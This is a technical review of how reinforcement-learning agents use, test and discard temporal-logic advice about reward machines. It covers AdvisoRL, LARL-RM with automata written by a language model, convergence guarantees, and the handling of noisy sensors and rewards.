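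This removes the need for someone to think of {a}, but it requires traces that show the relevant differences, and the current version works only if the environment is deterministic. Getting one correct fact from a designer may be much easier. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, by Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), lets a designer state such facts as diagrams of which events cause which others. An example is "The passenger cannot reach B without a pickup", which concerns the environment more than the reward.

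### Advice that steers exploration

Other methods use advice to decide what the agent should try next. This can help it find its first reward, but correct advice can slow it down later. In *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), an agent builds a model of a grid by trying unfamiliar actions. Temporal logic advice made it prefer unfamiliar actions that seemed to bring it closer to what the advice described. To judge this, the agent also needed an estimate of the distance to each object, which AdvisoRL doesn't require.

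On a map of 25 by 50 cells, the agent had to fetch a key and take it to a locked door while avoiding nails. The advice "get the key" is correct but leaves out the door and the nails. It improved the agent's early performance, but over 20 trials the agent typically reached the optimal policy later than without advice. Toro Icarte and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between exploring nearby cells, which quickly improves the model, and following the advice.

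The experiments also used ten harder generated maps, each with four rooms full of nails and holes. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door within 50,000 steps. Advice to fetch keys and go to doors didn't change that, because the agent always fell into a hole first. Advice to avoid holes and nails worked better, and combining the two worked best. How much incomplete advice helps therefore depends heavily on what it leaves out.

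In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026) found a similar trade-off with rules about which action to take. They learned the rules from a task of delivering coffee in an office grid and reused them in a task that also involves mail. One version of their method makes the suggested actions more likely early in training and gradually phases this out. It learned fastest at first, but its average return levelled off slightly above 0.65. Another version, which adds a term to the training objective to favour policies close to the rules, started more slowly but ended with the highest return.

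The ranking was different in a task where the agent must find the key that matches a door. On the largest grid with four keys, only the version that changes the action probabilities came close to the optimum. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) applies the same idea to deep Q-learning and reports better results than a reward machine baseline, also with imperfect rules. In both papers the rules concern actions in the current situation, so neither replicates the AdvisoRL experiment.

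### Advice learned from demonstrations

An agent can also learn temporal advice from examples. Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli presented a method for this in *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning*, a July 2026 workshop paper. They tested it on a task where a rover moves around a grid containing rocks of unknown quality. The rover gets a reward of 20 for sampling a good rock, −20 for sampling a bad one, and 10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock from a distance, but the check is less reliable the further away the rock is.

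For each action, a program looks for the shortest temporal formula that holds in demonstrations with high returns and fails in those with low returns. The agent turns the formulas into automata and favours actions that bring the automata closer to an accepting state. The advice influences the agent less as training goes on.

Skaisgiris and colleagues tested this on grids of size 5, 10 and 15, with five maps and eight random seeds. The temporal advice beat Q-learning without advice on all three sizes, most clearly on the larger grids. Two other kinds of learned advice did worse than no advice: rules that consider only the current moment, and rules for continuing an action over several steps. Both had helped planning programs in earlier work.

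However, most of the learned formulas are different ways of saying that the rover never checks rocks from a distance, which is a habit of the handcrafted policy that produced the good demonstrations. The formula for moving down, for example, is roughly "if the rover will ever check a rock from a distance, it must always move down". It separates the good demonstrations from the bad ones perfectly but contains no useful information about when to move down. High accuracy on demonstrations therefore doesn't mean that the advice describes the task.

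### Advice from people, and larger tasks

Neider and colleagues wrote the advice for their own experiments, knowing the true errand. Three of the four sets of advice in their table are the first one, two or three stops of that errand, in the right order. A designer with only partial knowledge might instead know the last stop, which was the least useful advice in the office experiment, or know {e} rather than {a} in the taxi experiment. The savings in the table are therefore closer to what well-chosen advice can achieve than to what a typical designer should expect.

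Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did use human advisers. On a 12-by-12 grid with holes, one person rated 5% or 10% of the cells before training. In another test, two people who each knew part of the map rated cells together. The advice improved learning even when it was uncertain. But rating a cell as good or bad is much easier than stating the order in which events must happen, so this is weak evidence that people can write useful automata.

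The AdvisoRL experiments also use small grids, short tasks and noise-free rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes methods of this kind as fragile when rewards are noisy, including those that use advice from users. *FORM* (2025) states that learning reward machines quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states and events grows. Advice could help more in larger tasks, where it rules out more wrong machines. But it could also stop being enough to keep learning feasible, because each additional kind of event doubles the number of labels in the formula.

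## How does the agent recognise wrong advice and recover from it?

An agent using AdvisoRL keeps each piece of advice until it receives a positive reward that the advice had ruled out. It then removes that piece permanently and looks for a new reward machine without it. The agent doesn't estimate how reliable the designer is or compare the pieces with each other, so it keeps wrong advice if it never earns a reward that contradicts it.

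### The loop

Before the first episode, the agent has the designer's advice automata, an empty store of traces, and a hypothesis machine that is compatible with all the advice. A one-state machine that gives 0 for everything will do, because it never gives a positive reward. In the algorithm of Neider and colleagues, the agent then repeats these steps:

1. It runs one episode, choosing actions from its Q-tables and updating them as it goes, and records the trace.
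2. It runs the hypothesis machine on the labels and compares the predicted rewards with the ones it received.
3. If any reward differs, it stores the trace as a counterexample.
4. It runs the advice automata on the trace and removes each one that rejects a label sequence for which the agent received a positive reward.
5. If it has stored a trace or removed an automaton, it searches for the smallest machine that is consistent with the stored traces and compatible with the remaining advice.
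6. It resets the Q-tables for the new machine, or carries some of the old values over.

The hypothesis never predicts a positive reward for a sequence that the advice rejects. A trace that contradicts the advice therefore also contradicts the hypothesis, so the agent always stores it. But many counterexamples to the hypothesis don't contradict the advice. If the agent expects 0 and loses 50, for example, the hypothesis is wrong, but the advice isn't contradicted because the advice automata don't cover losses.

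The agent can also judge each piece of advice separately, because each automaton rules out a positive reward for the sequences it rejects. If three automata reject a sequence that earns 100, all three are wrong, and the agent removes them. A single trace is enough to justify this, provided that the agent sensed the labels and rewards correctly.

Step 6 affects how much the agent has to relearn. Xu and colleagues copy Q-tables only between machine states that behave identically, and they prove that the optimal Q-values for two such states are the same. However, a single difference anywhere later in the task prevents the copy.

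Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. Their agent learns an automaton for a hidden pattern of events that changes how the environment behaves. After each search, the agent runs the beginnings of the stored counterexamples through the old and new automata. It uses the results to match each new state with an old one, whose Q-values become the new state's starting values. A poor match slows learning but doesn't affect the final result, because Q-learning converges from any starting values.

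### When the first success refutes the advice

In the office task, the agent must go to b, then d, then c. Suppose the task's designer supplies two pieces of advice: "eventually b" and "eventually d, then b". The first is correct and the second has the order wrong. The automaton for the second starts in a rejecting state, moves to another rejecting state when it reads d, and accepts only if it later reads b.

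At first, the agent walks onto c and loses 50, then onto g and loses 10. Both traces are counterexamples, and the hypothesis becomes a one-state machine that gives −50 for c and −10 for g. Neither trace contains a positive reward, so both pieces of advice remain. Then the agent happens to complete the errand:

| Label | Reward received | Reward predicted | "Eventually b" | "Eventually d, then b" |
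|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0 | accepts | rejects |
| d | 0 | 0 | accepts | rejects |
| c | 100 | −50 | accepts | rejects |

The rejections in the first two rows do not matter, because the agent received no reward there. In the last row, the second automaton rejects a sequence that has just earned 100, so the agent removes that automaton and keeps "eventually b".

From here, the agent learns as it would with "eventually b" alone. It loses 50 once by going straight from b to c, then moves on to three-state machines, and the only one that fits has the right order.

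The wrong advice did not harm the agent in this run. The search uses only reward values that occur in the stored traces, and none of those values is positive until the first success. Until then, no machine that the agent considers can violate the advice, so the advice doesn't affect the search. The advice first matters when a positive reward arrives, and if that reward contradicts a piece of advice, the agent removes the piece before the next search. This holds as long as the initial hypothesis doesn't contain positive rewards.

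### When the first success fits the wrong advice

An exploring agent may well visit d before it first reaches b. Its first successful trace could then be d, b, d, c, which also earns 100 because the early visit to d doesn't affect the reward. Both automata accept this trace, so the agent keeps both.

The smallest machine that fits has three states and gives 100 for d, then b, then c. The agent tries this, loses 50 and stores the trace. The next machine has four states and gives 100 for d, b, d, then c. From then on, the agent makes an unnecessary trip to d at the start of every errand, but it receives the rewards that its hypothesis predicts, so it has no reason to search again. The detour still lowers the value of the final reward, because the agent discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, 20 extra steps lower it by 18%.

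To discover the mistake, the agent would have to go to b, then d, then c without returning to b, but its hypothesis discourages this route. In the four-state machine, a visit to b changes nothing until the agent has been to d, so "b, then d" leads to the same state as d alone. The agent has lost 50 whenever it went to c from this state without having been to b. Its Q-values therefore favour going back to b, even when it has already been there and would earn 100 by going on to c.

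### The guarantee

Neider and colleagues state that the agent eventually escapes from situations like this. Let |M| and |A| again be the numbers of states of the environment and of the true reward machine, and let n be the number of states of the largest advice automaton. Their Lemma 1 requires episodes of at least

m = max{ 2 · |M| · (|A| + 1) · n, |M| · (|A| + 1)² }

steps. With such episodes, the agent almost surely (with probability 1) learns a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one for every label sequence that can occur in the environment. Theorem 2 adds that, under the same condition, AdvisoRL almost surely converges to an optimal policy. Neither result assumes that any of the advice is correct.

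The paper doesn't include a proof, but Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues outline one for their variant of the algorithm. Their outline and the arguments of Xu and Corazza and their colleagues together give a fairly complete picture of the proof. The first step is to show that every wrong piece of advice can be refuted by a short trace that earns a positive reward at the end of a sequence the advice rejects.

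The shortest trace that refutes the advice has at most |M| · |A| · n steps, because no combination of the agent's cell, the true machine's state and the advice automaton's state can occur before two different steps. If a combination did occur twice, we could cut out everything between the two occurrences. The agent could still walk the remaining route, because it would continue from the same cell. It would still receive the final reward, because the true machine would be in the same state, and the automaton would still reject for the same reason. The shortened trace would therefore also refute the advice, so the original could not have been the shortest. Corazza and colleagues use this argument to bound the length of counterexamples to a wrong hypothesis, and it works for advice in the same way.

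The second step relies on exploration, which gives each action a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions at any moment. Every route the environment allows therefore has a positive probability in each episode. If that probability never falls below a fixed positive value, the agent almost surely follows the route at some point.

The agent never removes a correct piece of advice, because no trace can contradict it. It removes a wrong piece as soon as it produces a trace that contradicts that piece. The designer supplied finitely many pieces and AdvisoRL never adds any, so the set of advice eventually stops changing.

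After that, the proof for JIRP applies, and the agent eventually settles on a hypothesis that no attainable episode contradicts. Xu and colleagues also show that JIRP's hypotheses never get smaller from one search to the next. In AdvisoRL, hypotheses can get smaller, but only when the agent removes a piece of advice, which it does finitely many times.

For 100 grid cells, a four-state reward machine and two-state advice, the first term in the lemma is 2 × 100 × 5 × 2 = 2,000 and the second is 100 × 5² = 2,500, so episodes of 2,500 steps are enough. The first term includes the size of the advice and presumably covers refuting wrong advice, while the second covers wrong hypotheses. Neider and colleagues say the requirement would fall to max{|M|, 2(|A| + 1)n}, which is 100 steps here, if every label sequence could occur. That doesn't apply to the office, where an agent can't reach b on one step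 and a distant d on the next.

The corresponding requirement for JIRP is about 10^31 steps for a grid of this size. The difference comes from a better proof, not from the advice. Xu and colleagues convert the environment into a deterministic automaton, which can need 2^|M| states. Corazza and colleagues point out that cutting out loops avoids the conversion. Even without advice, their argument gives 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 steps.

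The lemma gives another reason to keep pieces of advice separate, since only the largest automaton affects the sufficient episode length. Ten two-state pieces need episodes no longer than one piece does. If the designer combines them into a single automaton with 1,024 states, the sufficient length rises to about a million steps.

### How long it can take

The lemma limits the length of an episode but not the number of episodes. The agent that keeps making a detour through d gives a rough idea of that number. Suppose only one ten-step path leads from d to c, and the agent can move in four directions and never slips. If it moves at random, it follows this path with probability (1/4)^10, or about 1 in a million per try.

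An agent that follows its Q-values is much less likely than a random one to complete the path that would refute the advice. Suppose it takes a random action 10% of the time, and its Q-values are highest for a wrong direction at every step of the path. It takes the right step with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, and completes the path with probability 0.025^10, or about 1 in 10^16. That is ten billion times less likely than under random play. With one try per 1,000-step episode, the expected wait is about 10^19 steps. Without any advice, AdvisoRL typically needed less than half a million steps in its office experiment.

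This example is deliberately a bad case. On an open grid, if c is five cells east and five cells north of d, there are 252 shortest paths, and the chance rises to about 1 in 4 × 10^13. The preferred actions will usually also agree with some of the steps. But the proof allows for much longer refuting traces, up to 800 steps on the grid above. For a trace of that length, the exploration argument guarantees only that the agent finds it within about 10^1282 episodes on average.

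The guarantee also depends on the agent continuing to explore. Corazza and colleagues state this in their exploration lemma, which requires ε to stay above a fixed minimum throughout training. But programmers often reduce ε as the agent improves. If ε is 1/k in the k-th episode and the agent gets one try per episode, the chance that it ever makes those ten deviations is about 1 in a million, even over infinitely many episodes, and nearly all of that chance comes from the first episode.

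Neider and colleagues tested AdvisoRL with incorrect advice on the office task, but they report the result in one sentence, without figures. They call the algorithm robust because it quickly eliminated the incorrect advice and converged to an optimal policy. They do not say what the incorrect advice was or how many extra steps the algorithm needed because of it, and the paper does not link to code or a supplement where a reader could check.

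Quick elimination is to be expected if the first success usually refutes the advice. Delays arise when the first success fits the advice, but it is impossible to tell whether the tests included any such advice. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues normally ask a language model to replace rejected advice. They acknowledge that if nobody replaces it, learning might take longer than with no advice.

An agent could deliberately look for mistakes in the advice, though AdvisoRL does not. For example, the agent could spend some episodes on a hypothesis inferred from the stored traces alone. In the detour example, such a hypothesis would lead the agent to b, d, c after a few more failures.

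### Mistakes that remain

Some false beliefs never produce a contradiction. A designer may believe that going from d to c earns a reward and supply an automaton that accepts this sequence. The agent can lose 50 there any number of times without removing the automaton, because acceptance means only that the sequence may earn a reward.

Mistakes about sequences that can't occur also remain, such as "eventually e" in an office whose walls force the agent to cross e. Unless the formula includes a model of the environment, the hypothesis must track e and may need more states than the true machine. The episode length in Lemma 1 may then be too short. An extra state can also help, as the one added by {a} did in the taxi experiment.

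Two pieces of advice can also contradict each other. Suppose one colleague says the agent must reach b before d, and another says it must reach d before b. Together they rule out every positive reward for the errand. The search still finds a machine, because one that never gives a positive reward satisfies both. When the agent first earns a positive reward, it discards at least one of the two pieces of advice.

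In the office, the agent is rewarded for both b, d, c and d, b, d, c, so both colleagues are wrong. Which colleague's advice it removes depends on which sequence it happens to complete first. If that is b, d, c, it removes the second colleague's advice and keeps the first's, which does little harm because the best route normally begins with b. If it is d, b, d, c, the agent keeps the second colleague's advice and continues to make the detour. Even if five more colleagues agreed with the first, the agent would remove all their advice after that same trace.

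### Losing a whole automaton

The agent removes an entire automaton even if only a small part of it is wrong. For example, the automaton for the chain "eventually b, then d, then c" has four states and, with the eight labels that occur in the office, 32 transitions. Suppose the designer gets one transition wrong, believing that stepping on g after b cancels the visit to b, when it only incurs a penalty of 10.

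If the agent's first success is b, d, c, the automaton accepts it, and the agent immediately learns a three-state machine with the right order. Later it accidentally steps on g after visiting b. Its hypothesis includes the mistake, so it normally returns to b before going on, and the automaton accepts that sequence too. Eventually it happens to go directly from g to d and c, and receives a reward of 100. The automaton rejects b, g, d, c because of one transition, and the agent then removes all 32.

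The agent now has to find the smallest machine without advice. Its stored traces may contain only the visits to c and g on their own and the two successes. Two states are enough to fit these, so the hypothesis shrinks from three states to two. Before it returns to three states, the agent has to go straight from b to c and straight from d to c, losing 50 each time.

The agent may even have made these mistakes before. It stores only the traces that its hypothesis predicted wrongly, so if the earlier hypothesis correctly predicted the loss of 50 for going from b to c, the agent did not keep that trace. While the chain was in use, the agent didn't need the trace, because the advice already excluded the two-state machines. Once the chain is discarded, the agent has neither the advice nor the trace to rule them out. Storing every trace would prevent this, but it would make the formula longer and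 each search slower.

### Advice that only guides exploration

The agent does not need to remove wrong advice if advice affects only the order in which it explores, as in the key-and-door experiments. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues build this method on R-MAX in *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In R-MAX, the agent assumes that any action it does not yet know brings the highest possible reward.

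The agent avoids unknown actions that seem likely to violate the advice, such as stepping on a nail after being told "always avoid nails". But when only such actions remain unknown, it tries them too.

Eventually the agent knows every action it can reach, and it then computes its policy from what it has learned about the environment, without using the advice. The policy is optimal if actions have fixed outcomes and close to optimal otherwise, however bad the advice was. Toro Icarte and colleagues contrast this with hard constraints, which can eliminate the optimal policy if they are wrong. AdvisoRL's advice is a hard constraint for as long as the agent keeps it, because it limits which reward functions the agent can consider.

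The agent in this version of R-MAX never discards advice. If the agent steps on a nail, the episode can no longer satisfy "always avoid nails", and the automaton has no transition to follow. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method then returns the automaton to its state before the violation, so it keeps steering the agent away from nails.

Bad advice can still waste a limited amount of time. The map used by Toro Icarte and colleagues has 25 by 50 cells, so with four actions in each cell, and with or without the key, there are about 10,000 combinations to try. They also tested misleading advice, which sent the agent to a place far from any optimal path. They say the results were comparable to those for correct but incomplete advice, but omit the figures for lack of space. Neider and colleagues give no figures for wrong advice either.

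The guarantee for R-MAX relies on a Markovian reward. Their maps meet this condition because the state records whether the agent has the key. The office doesn't meet it, and the agent there first has to learn which visits matter.

Running R-MAX on pairs of a cell and a hypothesis state would not solve the problem either. In the earlier example, where the agent believes it must visit d before b, its hypothesis puts "b, then d" and d alone in the same state. Once the agent has gone from d to c and lost 50, R-MAX would treat that step as known and never try it again, so the agent would never discover that the same step earns 100 after b and then d. Occasional random actions would give it a small chance of discovering this.

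## Can wrong advice be corrected instead of discarded?

AdvisoRL discards a whole automaton even when only one of its transitions is wrong. But the trace that refutes an automaton also contains information about how to fix it. LARL-RM, a 2024 variant of AdvisoRL by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, uses that information. In LARL-RM, a language model writes the advice instead of a human expert. When a reward contradicts the advice, the algorithm prompts the model with the trace to generate a new automaton.

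### What one counterexample leaves open

Suppose the advice is the chain "eventually b, then d, then c", with the false belief that stepping on g after b cancels the visit to b. The agent visits b, g, d and c in that order and earns a reward of 100, but the advice automaton rejects the sequence. A program could try to repair the automaton by redirecting a single transition so that it accepts the sequence.

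If we ignore steps on which nothing happens, there are eight ways to do this, and all eight resulting automata also accept the agent's earlier success, b, d, c. One restores the correct chain, six give advice that is true but weaker, such as "eventually b, then c", and one is still wrong. The wrong one accepts as soon as it reads c in its starting state, so it rejects b, g, d, b, c, which also earns 100.

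So the trace shows that something is wrong but not how to correct it. Choosing the right correction takes knowledge of the task, such as whether g could plausibly undo a visit to b.

### How LARL-RM writes and replaces advice

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues use driving as their example. They first tell the model that it is an expert in American road traffic rules and ask it how to turn right at an intersection, step by step. The model produces a list in plain English, with steps such as approaching in the right lane, signalling, and checking for traffic and pedestrians. In further prompts, they ask it to match these steps to the events the agent can sense and the actions it can take, and then to work out the automaton's states and transitions. For more complicated tasks, they instead give the model a few example automata with descriptions, which don't have to come from the same subject.

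The agent then learns as it does in AdvisoRL until it earns a positive reward that the automaton had ruled out. At that point, the algorithm

1. adds the rewarded label sequence to the prompt;
2. asks the model for a new automaton and reduces the remaining number of requests by one;
3. searches for the smallest reward machine that is consistent with the stored traces and compatible with the new automaton;
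4. resets the Q-tables.

The new automaton may reject the same sequence again, and the search would then never end. The published pseudocode makes one request and then starts the search, so a programmer has to add a check in between. This check can cover every stored trace and needs no further episodes. It would miss only mistakes that none of the agent's stored successes reveal.

### Why the number of requests needs a limit

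The convergence proof for AdvisoRL relies on the designer supplying finitely many pieces of advice. That assumption fails if a model can always send another automaton. Suppose the model keeps sending automata that treat g as part of the errand. After the agent earns 100 for b, d, c, the model returns an automaton that requires g except when the sequence is exactly b, d, c. The agent then earns 100 for b, b, d, c, and the model adds another exception. Infinitely many successful sequences avoid g, so this could go on forever, even though each new automaton fits everything the agent has seen.

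Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prevent this with a fixed budget of requests. Language models sometimes make things up, so the proof allows every answer to be wrong. With a budget of five replacements, the agent receives at most six automata, including the original. The agent almost surely refutes each wrong automaton eventually and never refutes a correct one. After a finite number of changes, it has either compatible advice or none, so the rest of the proof is the same as for AdvisoRL. The proof assumes that the last wrong automaton is removed once the budget has run out, but the pseudocode omits this step.

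The episode length that the proof requires grows with the largest automaton the model supplies during the run, and the budget does not limit the size of the automata. In the earlier example with 100 cells and a four-state reward machine, an automaton with 50 states instead of two would raise the sufficient length from 2,500 steps to 50,000. Nobody can know in advance how large the automata will be, so a designer who wants the guarantee also has to set a maximum size.

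The budget also does not limit how much time each wrong automaton can waste. An agent that has learned to make an unnecessary detour may take an extremely long time to discover the mistake, and with five replacements this could happen six times. In a bad case, discarding the advice after the first contradiction would be quicker.

### Two driving tasks

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested LARL-RM with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old. In their first task, a car on a small grid must reach intersection J and then intersection b, and it may proceed only when the light is green and the way is clear of cars and pedestrians. GPT-3.5-Turbo's automaton required only the visit to J under these conditions, so its advice was correct but partial. The car learned the optimal policy faster with this advice than without it.

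In the second task, the car earns the reward for reaching b by any route. The model first wrote an automaton that required J before b, a sensible route that the reward does not depend on. After a counterexample, it returned an automaton that required only b with a green light and a clear way. The car again learned faster than without advice, even though the original advice was wrong.

An appendix compares ignoring wrong advice with replacing it. In the first task, the car could take longer to reach the optimal policy when the algorithm ignored the wrong automaton than when it had no advice. When the model replaced the automaton, learning was again faster than without advice. This fits the office results, where an agent that loses a whole chain has to repeat old mistakes.

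Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues say that LARL-RM speeds up convergence by 30%, but don't explain how they calculated this. They show average reward curves from five runs per condition, compared with 30 runs per set of advice in the AdvisoRL experiment. Five runs can be enough to establish a large difference. If advice had no effect, the chance that all five runs with advice would beat all five without it is 1 in 252. But the average curves don't show whether this happened.

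A more serious limitation is that repeated runs vary the agent's exploration but not the advice. The results for wrong advice appear to depend on one wrong automaton per task, and in the second task, the model only had to remove an unnecessary stop. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about road rules. The experiments show that replacing advice can work, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a model's second answer is better than its first.

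### How well do newer models write reward machines?

Parac, Ardon and colleagues measured how accurately Gemma-4-31B, a much newer model, turns task descriptions into reward machines. They ran the model ten times on each of 12 tasks, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". In 114 of the 120 runs, its machine gave the same outputs as an expert's for every label sequence. The other six machines were malformed, which a program can detect before training starts. When the researchers also gave the model the list of events, all 120 machines were correct. But they trained their agents with the expert's machines, so the experiment doesn't show how the six failures would have affected learning.

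This was a translation test, because each description already stated the complete task. In LARL-RM, the model has to use general knowledge about driving to guess what earns reward. Even a perfect translator would reproduce a designer's mistakes. If the designer mistakenly writes that the errand starts at g, the model will produce a well-formed automaton for the wrong task.

Comparing a reward machine with an expert's also requires someone to have the correct one already. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as a critic instead. One model writes a reward machine and the code that detects its events, the critic comments on both, and the first model revises them over several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round. The agent then trains on the sum of the environment's rewards and the machine's, and it never discards the machine, whatever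 rewards it receives.

Averaged over three runs, agents given the machines that GPT-4o wrote in this way solved several grid tasks involving keys and locked doors. Agents without the machines made no progress on those tasks. To measure correctness, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had various open models write machines for 1,000 tasks and used Qwen3-30B to grade them. Larger models scored higher, and Qwen3-32B was among the best. But Qwen3-30B is from the same family as Qwen3-32B and may make the same mistakes, so its grades are weaker evidence than an exact comparison with an expert's machine.

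### Asking about one sequence at a time

A language model can answer questions about an automaton instead of writing the whole automaton at once. *L*LM* (2024) builds on a classic method in which a learner asks a teacher whether particular sequences belong to the target set, then assembles an automaton from the answers. Here the teacher is a language model that may answer "unsure", and the learner can ask it only a limited number of questions.

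In the experiments with L*, the classic learning algorithm, an "unsure" answer counts as "no". Counting it as "yes" would be safer for advice about rewards, because accepting too many sequences never makes such advice wrong.

*CEDAR* (2026) adds trial runs to this approach. When the model answers the same question inconsistently, the learner reconciles the answers. It then finds a shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state and carries it out as a plan. The trace becomes a counterexample if the automaton accepts but the agent hasn't reached its goal, or if failed steps leave no path to acceptance. These trials are meant to correct systematic errors, which asking the model again may not reveal.

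*CEDAR* can therefore correct an automaton that accepts too much. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes the general rule that a counterexample shows a hypothesis to be either too restrictive or too general. LARL-RM requests a replacement only when its advice is too restrictive. After a contradiction, the model could return an automaton that accepts every sequence. No reward would contradict this automaton, but it would not help the agent.

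The two methods differ because they define acceptance differently. In *CEDAR*, an accepted sequence should achieve the goal, so a failure is evidence against the automaton, whereas in LARL-RM an accepted sequence only might earn a reward. LARL-RM could still include failed attempts in the prompt as hints, for example that the sequence d, b, c lost 50, which may help keep the model's advice specific.

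### How much does bad advice slow learning?

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) looked at the effects of flawed advice in more detail, although the advice concerned actions and not rewards. Kadkol and Wong had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write rules for acting in small grid worlds, where the agent saw only the part of the grid in front of it. Some rules made the agent oscillate, repeating the same few actions without progress, or loop around a room back to where it had been. Others left out a skill or put the steps in the wrong order.

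Such failures arise from many interacting rules, so it is hard to measure how bad a piece of advice is. Kadkol and Wong therefore took a working model-written policy and deliberately damaged it. The task was to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The policy had eight skills, and they made 15 damaged versions by replacing one or two skills, drawn from a set of five, with random actions. They ran each version five times.

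The agent first used the damaged policy to estimate how promising each situation was, rather than copying the advice directly. It started with no preference between actions, but followed the advice on some of its exploratory steps during training. An agent without advice earned almost no reward.

When the advice gave random actions for picking up the key or opening the door, it still scored about 0.88 when followed without learning, and the agent reached about 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps. Without the skill of finding the box, the advice scored only about 0.2, and the agent reached a comparable level only near the end of training. When the skills of going to the door and finding the box were both random, the agent levelled off at around 0.6. Performance therefore depended more on how important the missing skill was than on whether the advice contained an error.

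Agents that learned directly from the advised actions did worse. They started well, but their performance fell to almost zero between 500,000 and one million steps because further learning overwrote the copied behaviour before they found anything better. With one damaged skill, they had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 after two million steps.

Kadkol and Wong also wrote bad, good and best versions of the advice by hand, to imitate the range of quality they had seen from the model. All three versions led to similar results within a million steps when the task was just to reach a square or to unlock a door, so bad advice mainly affected early learning in those tasks. The effect lasted in the longer task with the box, where the agent with the bad version levelled off near 0.1, while the others started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving.

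The bad version couldn't put the steps in order and might try the door before fetching the key. This suggests that errors about order, which is what advice automata most often describe, are especially harmful in long tasks. But the three versions differed in several ways at once. The damaged skills are also a mild test, because random actions sometimes succeed by chance, while an agent that consistently follows a false rule may fail every time.

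### Asking a person again

The proof for LARL-RM would still hold if the replacements came from a person, since it allows every answer to be wrong. The main practical difference is how many replacements can be requested. A model can read a trace and return an automaton at any time, so a limit of 20 requests is reasonable. A designer has to understand the trace first, and may be willing to answer only two or three.

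People were already part of the process in some of this research. In the study by Kadkol and Wong, the researchers watched each policy run and described its failures to the model in plain English. The simplest task needed no corrections, and the longest needed about six. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven environments or groups of environments, and a person had to step in for three of them:

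- In a task with a key and a box, the machine did not allow for the agent dropping the key.
- In a corridor with several rooms, it gave too few intermediate rewards, and the person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors.
- In robot tasks, the sizes of its rewards led the robot to grasp an object and then not move it, so the person rescaled them.

These faults wouldn't trigger a replacement in LARL-RM, because none of them rules out a reward that the agent could earn. A person watching the agent can notice that advice is unhelpful even when no reward contradicts it. The person also doesn't need to write an automaton, since in the first two cases a comment in plain English was enough for the model to revise the machine.

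A person may take hours or days to answer. The agent doesn't have to wait, because it can remove the refuted automaton, as AdvisoRL does, continue without it, and add the correction when it arrives. The designer could also look at several contradictions together, which would help show what they have in common.

How much a second request helps depends on why the first answer was wrong. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of being correct, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three replacements is correct. But the same misconception can be behind every answer, whether from a model or a person, and then asking three times is no better than asking once. A designer who recognises the misconception can also correct other advice that depends on it. None of these studies measured how often people repeat their mistakes when they see a counterexample.

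A designer may also say that the advice is right and the trace is wrong. If the agent crossed g but its sensor missed it, the trace b, d, c does not refute "eventually g", and changing the advice would introduce an error.

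## What if the evidence against the advice is itself unreliable?

AdvisoRL removes advice after one contradiction, which is safe only if the agent senses every event and reward correctly. If the sensor misses b during a successful office errand, the agent stores the trace d, c with a reward of 100 and permanently removes the correct advice "eventually b".

Even a low error rate makes this likely over time. If 2% of rewarded episodes falsely contradict a correct piece of advice, the advice survives 100 of them with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. (The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent.)

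Sensor errors can also delay the removal of wrong advice. If the sensor falsely reports g during a successful run, the run appears to fit the advice "eventually g" even though g never happened. The next success may still refute the advice. But advice removed because of a false contradiction is never restored, so an agent with an unreliable sensor tends to lose correct advice along with the wrong advice.

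Noisy rewards cause the same problem much faster. Suppose the reward for an ordinary step varies slightly around 0, so about half of these steps give a tiny positive reward. The first positive reward before the agent reaches b contradicts "eventually b", so the agent discards the advice almost immediately.

### Weighing contradictions

The agent could instead keep a probability that each piece of advice is right and update it with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure of a piece of advice. If the advice is right, 2% of rewarded episodes contradict it because of sensor errors, compared with 50% if it is wrong.

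The odds that the advice is right start at 9 to 1. Each contradiction multiplies them by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each rewarded episode without a contradiction multiplies them by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

| Evidence | Odds that the advice is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One contradiction | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |
| Two contradictions | 0.014 to 1 | 1.4% |
| One contradiction, then five successes that fit | 10.4 to 1 | 91% |

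One contradiction makes the advice doubtful, and a second makes it almost certainly wrong. But if the first was a sensor error, a few ordinary successes restore the agent's confidence in the advice. This works only if the agent keeps the automaton after it stops using it.

The calculation depends on two assumptions that could easily fail. The first is that errors are independent. If the sensor always misses b when the agent arrives from the north, an agent that has learned that route will keep collecting the same false contradiction.

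The second is the 50% rate for wrong advice, which depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent has learned the unnecessary detour through d, nearly all its successes fit the wrong advice, and the calculation would count each one as support. The agent would have to estimate how often its current policy would expose the mistake.

### When rewards vary at random

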